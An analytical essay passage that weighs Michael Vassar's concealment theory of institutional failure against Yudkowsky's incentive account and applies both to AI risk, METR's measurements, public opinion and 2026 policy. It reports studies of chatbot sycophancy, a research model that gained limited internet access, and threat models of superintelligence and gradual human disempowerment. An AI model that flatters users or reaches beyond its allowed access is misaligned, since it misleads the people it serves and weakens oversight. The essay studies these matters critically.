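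The hospital did have a motive, and people with a common motive can obstruct someone without ever meeting to discuss it. But the motive explains nothing if the board treated everyone that way. The board's records could settle this if someone compared several years of delays for low-risk studies that might embarrass the hospital with delays for those that could not. Alexander would be right if the delays were about the same, but Vassar would have a case if the embarrassing studies took much longer. Vassar also thinks that the system was designed "in real time, on the fly" to stop Alexander in particular, but nobody designed the pen rule for him if it was in the handbook before he applied. Emails might show whether the reviewers understood what the study could reveal.

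Without those records, Alexander's explanation is the better one, because it needs only rigid rules and people who are afraid to bend them. Vassar replies that Alexander is so committed to mistake theory that he can't see a conspiracy against him. That may be a reason not to rely on Alexander's judgement of the staff, but it isn't evidence that they conspired.

### Failure without concealment

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a rival explanation for many of the same failures. He calls society's failure to solve seemingly solvable problems "civilizational inadequacy" and attributes it mainly to incentives and poor coordination. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives three causes. The people who could fix a problem may gain nothing by doing so. They may be unable to get reliable information from those who have it. Or a system may be broken in several places, so that nobody can improve it alone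 even though everyone would benefit if they all changed together.

In one of his main examples, American hospitals gave some infants who could not absorb food an intravenous fat solution that damaged their livers. Doctors had published good results with a different solution, but most hospitals kept using the old one for years. The harm could continue without anyone hiding those results. In a milder example, many scientists would like to stop publishing in expensive academic journals, but a scientist who stops alone may lose a job to someone who doesn't.

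If concealment keeps a bad system going, as Vassar argues, insiders should avoid the subject and punish those who raise it, whereas if poor coordination does, as Yudkowsky argues, they may complain openly for decades while nothing changes. Scientists complain about journals all the time, which fits Yudkowsky's theory. The boss in Jackall's book who avoids guilty knowledge fits Vassar's. Both causes will often be present, because someone who profits from a bad arrangement has a reason to hide how bad it is. To show that concealment is the main cause, Vassar would need cases where the incentives were good and people hid the truth anyway, or where exposing the truth was enough to fix the problem.

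Explanations based on incentives can also be too pessimistic. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem of making AI friendly on its own, and that he did not particularly expect this to change. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt answered that there was a lot of incentive to get an AI's values right. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected this still to be true in 30 years. AI companies started paying people to work on the problem much sooner than that, though they have not solved it.

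### Could anything count against the theory?

Critics in the rationalist community have complained that they can't find a definite claim in these writings. One of them summarized Hoffman's essays as the idea that people are sometimes hypocritical, which he accepted and found unsurprising. He suspected a stronger message, perhaps that everybody is a hypocrite about everything, but that sounded silly once he put it into words. A defender answered that Hoffman makes a more specific claim, which is that people treat certain kinds of dishonesty as normal, avoid noticing that they do, and push back in predictable ways against anyone who uses the plain word for it. This is a good defence of Hoffman because one can check whether people push back.

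It works less well for Vassar's interview. Greenberg asked Vassar what he would say to listeners who don't feel they are falsifying their preferences. Vassar said that many people do feel it but won't say so, and that the others falsify their preferences much less but falsify their feelings. A listener's denial therefore fits the theory as well as a confession would. He also thinks some conflict theorists pretend to be mistake theorists, so apparent good faith can't count against the theory either.

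Vassar is often much more certain than his evidence allows. He said it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that Google could do without 90 per cent of its engineers, and was unsure only whether the true figure was 99 per cent. When Greenberg suggested that many Google projects fail because most new things fail, Vassar answered that a rough calculation with Google's resources would rule this out, but he didn't do the calculation. He also guessed that Greenberg and Alexander were less inclined to conflict theory than 99.9999 per cent of Americans over 30 with above-median incomes. There are roughly 100 million such people, so both men would have to be among the hundred or so least inclined to it, which no survey could establish.

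Mowshowitz ran into a similar difficulty. When readers said that their large employers were not mazes, he replied that his readers tend to avoid mazes when choosing jobs, that people who disagree are the most likely to comment, and that people inside a maze often fail to notice it. Each reply is reasonable, but together they would let him discount almost any favourable report from an employee. He did ask for numbers and case studies, which would be harder to dismiss.

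Another complaint is that talk of hidden enemies attracts listeners whether or not it is true. Hoffman answers that the adversary is a pattern of behaviour that spreads across many people, and that stories with a dramatic villain are usually less helpful. Vassar's 2021 account is mostly consistent with this, since the hospital staff he describes think they are being kind.

On 24 September 2025 the podcast DemystifySci released an interview with Vassar titled "1000 Year Plan to Crush Thought". The wording may be the podcast's and stronger than Vassar's own. Taken literally, the title would need evidence that people intended the result and that their successors kept the same aim for centuries, which the 2021 account did not need.

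Governments have tried to keep particular groups ignorant. Before the Civil War several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and South Africa's Bantu Education Act of 1953 set up inferior schools for Black children. Rulers have also used schools to produce obedient subjects, as Prussia did in the eighteenth century. But these were separate governments with different aims, and they wrote their policies into law. Over the same thousand years Europe went from hardly any universities to thousands, and in the last two centuries the share of the world's adults who can read rose from about one in eight to nearly seven in eight. A school can teach reading while discouraging independent thought, but people who wanted to crush thought would still have had good reason to stop the spread of reading, and nobody stopped it over the long run.

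## What the diagnosis says about AI (2021 to 2026)

Vassar applied his account of institutions to AI most fully in a conversation with Cade Metz, Jessica Taylor and Zack Davis on 2 October 2025. Metz asked why a group devoted to better reasoning had become so afraid of AI. Vassar thought it was stranger that an educated journalist needed to ask.

### Why more information would not help

In the transcript that Davis published, Vassar says the danger is obvious to anyone who has not learned to ignore it. He points to a long tradition of stories about creations that escape their makers, from the ancient tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to *Frankenstein* and the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". He says he and Yudkowsky found that cab drivers and people in shops responded more reasonably to the argument than educated people did. Cab drivers had a strong intuition that humanity shouldn't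 make itself extinct, while members of the elite tended to wonder whether extinction was just the nature of things. Vassar says this is why Yudkowsky wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with Nate Soares.

Vassar accepts that obvious things can be false, but he is puzzled that people act as if this one were false and never explain why they think so. He concludes that they want to remain able to deny that they understood. Metz kept saying "got it" and "I'm with you", and Vassar and Davis complained that he said this exactly when he had not understood the point. Someone who never admits to understanding a warning never has to act on it, however often it is repeated.

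Vassar told Metz that "the really important question is not AI" but what people who reject objectivity are doing, and how to stop them from killing everyone else. He contrasted the dangerous AI, which does not exist yet, with Metz, who was sitting in front of him. He still took the risk from AI seriously, and had just called the probability of disaster "essentially certainty". He meant that people who can't compare evidence honestly can't deal with AI or any other danger they have to understand in advance. But a few minutes earlier, Metz had said that bricks exist while this AI may or may not, and Vassar had refused to let him make the same distinction between real and hypothetical threats.

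The argument has several weak steps. Old stories are poor evidence, because people have also told stories about dragons for thousands of years. Some sceptics do explain themselves, as Ben Goertzel did in 2010 when he rejected the Institute's premises. Even saying that this is the nature of things gives a reason. And a person who acts as if AI were safe may sincerely doubt the danger, or may believe that a rival will build it anyway. Information could persuade a sincere doubter, but someone worried about a rival needs an agreement with that rival, which honesty alone does not provide.

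Vassar's practical advice is to speak to the people who still want the truth. He thinks these are mostly ordinary people, because powerful people share with each other the idea that there is only power and no truth. In 2008 the founders hoped to teach anyone who would listen, including the institutions.

### The *New York Times* and the rationalists

Vassar's main example of an institution that has given up objectivity was the *Times*, Metz's newspaper. In his account, the *Times* still claimed to aim for objectivity in 2008 but now claims not to, and its concern has shifted from what is true to who is a friend.

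Davis quoted the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who had written that the *Times* decided to cover technology companies in a highly oppositional way. Metz replied that Yglesias wasn't there and didn't necessarily know, and that editors have always had to choose which stories to cover. Vassar answered that nobody ever thought objectivity meant covering everything, and he was right that choosing stories is a separate matter. Near the end Metz told the others, "I believe in the truth. I believe in objectivity."

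Metz could be wrong about his own work, but his statement counts against the claim that the *Times* openly rejects the idea. A 2023 essay by its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, in the *Columbia Journalism Review* also counts against it. Sulzberger defended following the facts wherever they lead, although he preferred the word "independence" to "objectivity". Vassar praised a recent book on crimes among special forces at Fort Bragg as journalism of the old kind, so he grants that reporters can still do it, at least when the subject suits their politics. A better test would be to compare how often the paper corrected or dropped a story when new evidence appeared in 2008 with how often it does so now.

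Davis had a narrower worry, that Metz would describe the rationalists only as a strange group with influence in Silicon Valley. Davis thought that description was true, but that readers of such a book would learn about the people who fear AI without learning whether their arguments were correct.

Vassar was just as hard on the rationalists. Asked why they had stopped thinking, he said, "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable." Davis offered more specific evidence, saying that people in the community, including Yudkowsky, now treat it as naive to expect someone to explain why they wrote one thing in 2009 and the opposite in 2016, and that the moderators of LessWrong had just banned one of the site's sharpest critics. Taylor said that many people there were cheering for Yudkowsky's book when they should have been trying to work out which parts were right.

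But Taylor also remembered Yudkowsky recently admitting that he had been wrong to expect AI to pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, after someone pointed out that it had hovered around human level for a while. Taylor and Davis openly criticized *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Taylor thought its happy ending, in which a short delay saves everyone, looked like propaganda. Campaigning may have crowded out some of the community's thinking, but this much internal disagreement shows that the thinking has not stopped.

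### How likely is AI to kill you today?

Taylor spread the risk evenly over a hundred years, which made the daily risk 1 in 36,500 times the chance that a superintelligence kills you. Metz had suggested a car accident as an alternative to the brick, and Vassar said that was much less likely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 107 a day. In a population of 340 million, that is a daily risk of 1 in 3.2 million. On Taylor's assumption, AI is the greater danger today if a superintelligence has more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of killing you.

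The table's results depend mostly on the assumption about timing. In every case, a superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of killing any given person, and only the date changes.

| When superintelligence arrives | Chance that it kills you today | Compared with a road death |
|---|---|---|
| On a random day in the next 100 years | 1 in 73,000 | 44 times as likely |
| On a random day in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 730,000 | 4 times as likely |
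| 1 chance in 10,000 this year, spread evenly | 1 in 7.3 million | less than half as likely |
| Certainly not in the next ten years | 0 | impossible |

Metz was right to keep insisting on the word "today". Vassar said that an AI that killed everyone today would be one that nobody in the room had heard of. Davis imagined a secret laboratory and called that fairly improbable. A serious estimate for today would have to include how improbable, and spreading the probability evenly over a century doesn't account for secret laboratories.

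Metz then asked why anyone would spend a life on something so unlikely. Here the daily figure is misleading in the other direction, because the assumption that makes superintelligence improbable today also makes it certain within the century. Even if one person were equally likely to die from either, the two dangers would not be equally bad, because a car accident kills a few people at a time while everyone else carries on.

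### Chatbots as conformists and as witnesses

In the 2021 Clearer Thinking interview, Vassar compared people who don't think to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 wrote by predicting which words were likely to come next. Vassar said that someone writing a postmodernist academic paper does much the same, aiming at the "central tendency" of what a person with that training and employer would write. He said the writer might add a few original thoughts, but these affect the paper about as much as a few sentences typed into GPT-3 affected its output. He then extended the comparison to ordinary people, saying they never do what Spencer Greenberg would call thinking. Greenberg found this very implausible, and Vassar said there wasn't time to convince him.

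A paper can resemble others in its field because the author is imitating them or because everyone is working carefully on the same problem. The comparison to text predictors is also weaker than it used to be. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If a machine trained to predict text can do that, calling somebody a text predictor no longer shows that they can't reason.

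By 2025 Vassar wanted language models to take part in the argument. He called them a "neutral third party" that would stop people pretending not to know what everybody knows. He first tried Google's Gemini, without much success. Then he asked Anthropic's Claude to explain how the worldview of the *Times* had changed since 2008. Claude answered that the paper had once aspired to objectivity but had become openly progressive, and Vassar was delighted that it did so well on the first attempt.

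The question assumed that the lens had changed. Vassar had also told a chatbot that Metz was avoiding the truth, and said he hoped the chatbot would call out "total nonsense, stonewalling". Language models are known to follow such cues. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to fit their answers to the user's stated views, partly because the people who rate answers in training sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

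Political bias is another problem, though here it may help Vassar. In 2025, Sean Westwood and colleagues had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions, and even Democrats thought most of the models leaned left. A model with that slant should be less likely to criticise a newspaper for being progressive. But readers' impressions of slant don't show which answers are false, and a leading question can affect an answer more than the model's slant does.

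Metz raised a different objection when he and Davis disagreed about whether one of Metz's articles had used a source's words fairly. Davis had shown him assessments from two chatbots that it hadn't. Metz said he had spoken to the source several times, had told her exactly what the sentence would say, and had her agreement. Vassar called this a non sequitur. Metz's answer was a good one, though, because a chatbot that has only the text can assess how it reads but not what happened on the phone.

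Chatbots can still do part of the job Vassar wants by restating what each person has said and listing what follows from it, which makes feigned confusion harder to keep up. Vassar could have come closer to neutrality by letting Metz write half the questions, reversing the premise, and hiding which side was asking.

### The dispute over METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In an email to Metz in August 2025, Davis recalled Vassar saying that this work was "probably bogus", and added "if I recall correctly". As Davis remembered it, Vassar reasoned that companies would be selling more impressive AI agents if METR were measuring what it claimed to measure.

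The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the trend but questioned the units. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent, though a systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier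 than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The objection Vassar is remembered as making was about practical use, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day and are running more experiments because of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's internal figures, agents finish without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). The 46 per cent success rate suggests a time horizon of roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure.

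The gap grows when the work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with an extrapolation of METR's results for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, therefore about 12 minutes. Part of the reason is that METR mostly needs tasks a computer can mark, and real work is messier. This is close to what Vassar reportedly suspected, and it would explain why the scores were more impressive than the products.

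"Bogus" is still the wrong word, because METR's measure tracks a real and very fast improvement on a particular kind of task. METR also looked for other kinds of tasks and published results that make the models look worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By changing its tests when they miss something, METR is doing what Vassar says institutions have stopped doing.

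METR's work inside Anthropic is more ambiguous. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central finding is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public therefore has to take a very important conclusion largely on trust. This is concealment, but the motive is an ordinary commercial one, and METR had secured the right to tell readers about it.

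### What institutions did in 2026

Vassar's claim about ordinary people has held up well. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, includes a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The polls do not show that people have understood the argument, since someone can worry about AI because of a film.

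His claim about elites has proved much less accurate. It was already too strong when he made it, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that September, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

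Some institutions have also acted. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

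Vassar told Metz that if anyone thought, "no one would build it". If thinking means giving up the technology, hardly anyone in the industry has met his standard, and he could point out that all these companies are still building it. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days. The state laws mostly require companies to write things down, and none of them stops a company from training a superintelligence.

But people who were hiding their knowledge would not write open letters about it. The employees and executives describe the danger in public and ask for rules that would also bind their rivals, as people do when they would lose too much by stopping alone. Yudkowsky's account of civilizational inadequacy, based on incentives and poor coordination, predicts this better than Vassar's does. Some executives may want rules that happen to suit their own companies. To find out, we can check whether they support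 rules that would cost them money.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on institutions, but for a different reason. Vassar thinks institutions already fail because people in them have stopped seeking the truth. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well today, largely because they can't run without people. They expect these systems to serve people less well as AI takes over the work, even if nobody lies and no AI rebels.

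Wages are the simplest case. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on employing people will lose to competitors that don't. Wages will then fall, and ordinary buyers will have less influence over what companies make.

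A similar thing could happen to governments. They now need citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army and police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and many of them represent those citizens poorly. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less. It could pay everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on it for their living while having less power over it.

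The paper's argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, including supervising AI, and on people losing their political power along with their jobs. The second step is not inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that the quality of institutions when automation comes could matter a great deal. If so, the institutional failure that worries Vassar and the danger the paper describes would reinforce each other.

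The two accounts call for different remedies. Vassar wants people who will say openly what they know. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure and protect human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. Even if a perfectly honest government published these figures every year, its citizens could still lose control, because a country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not.
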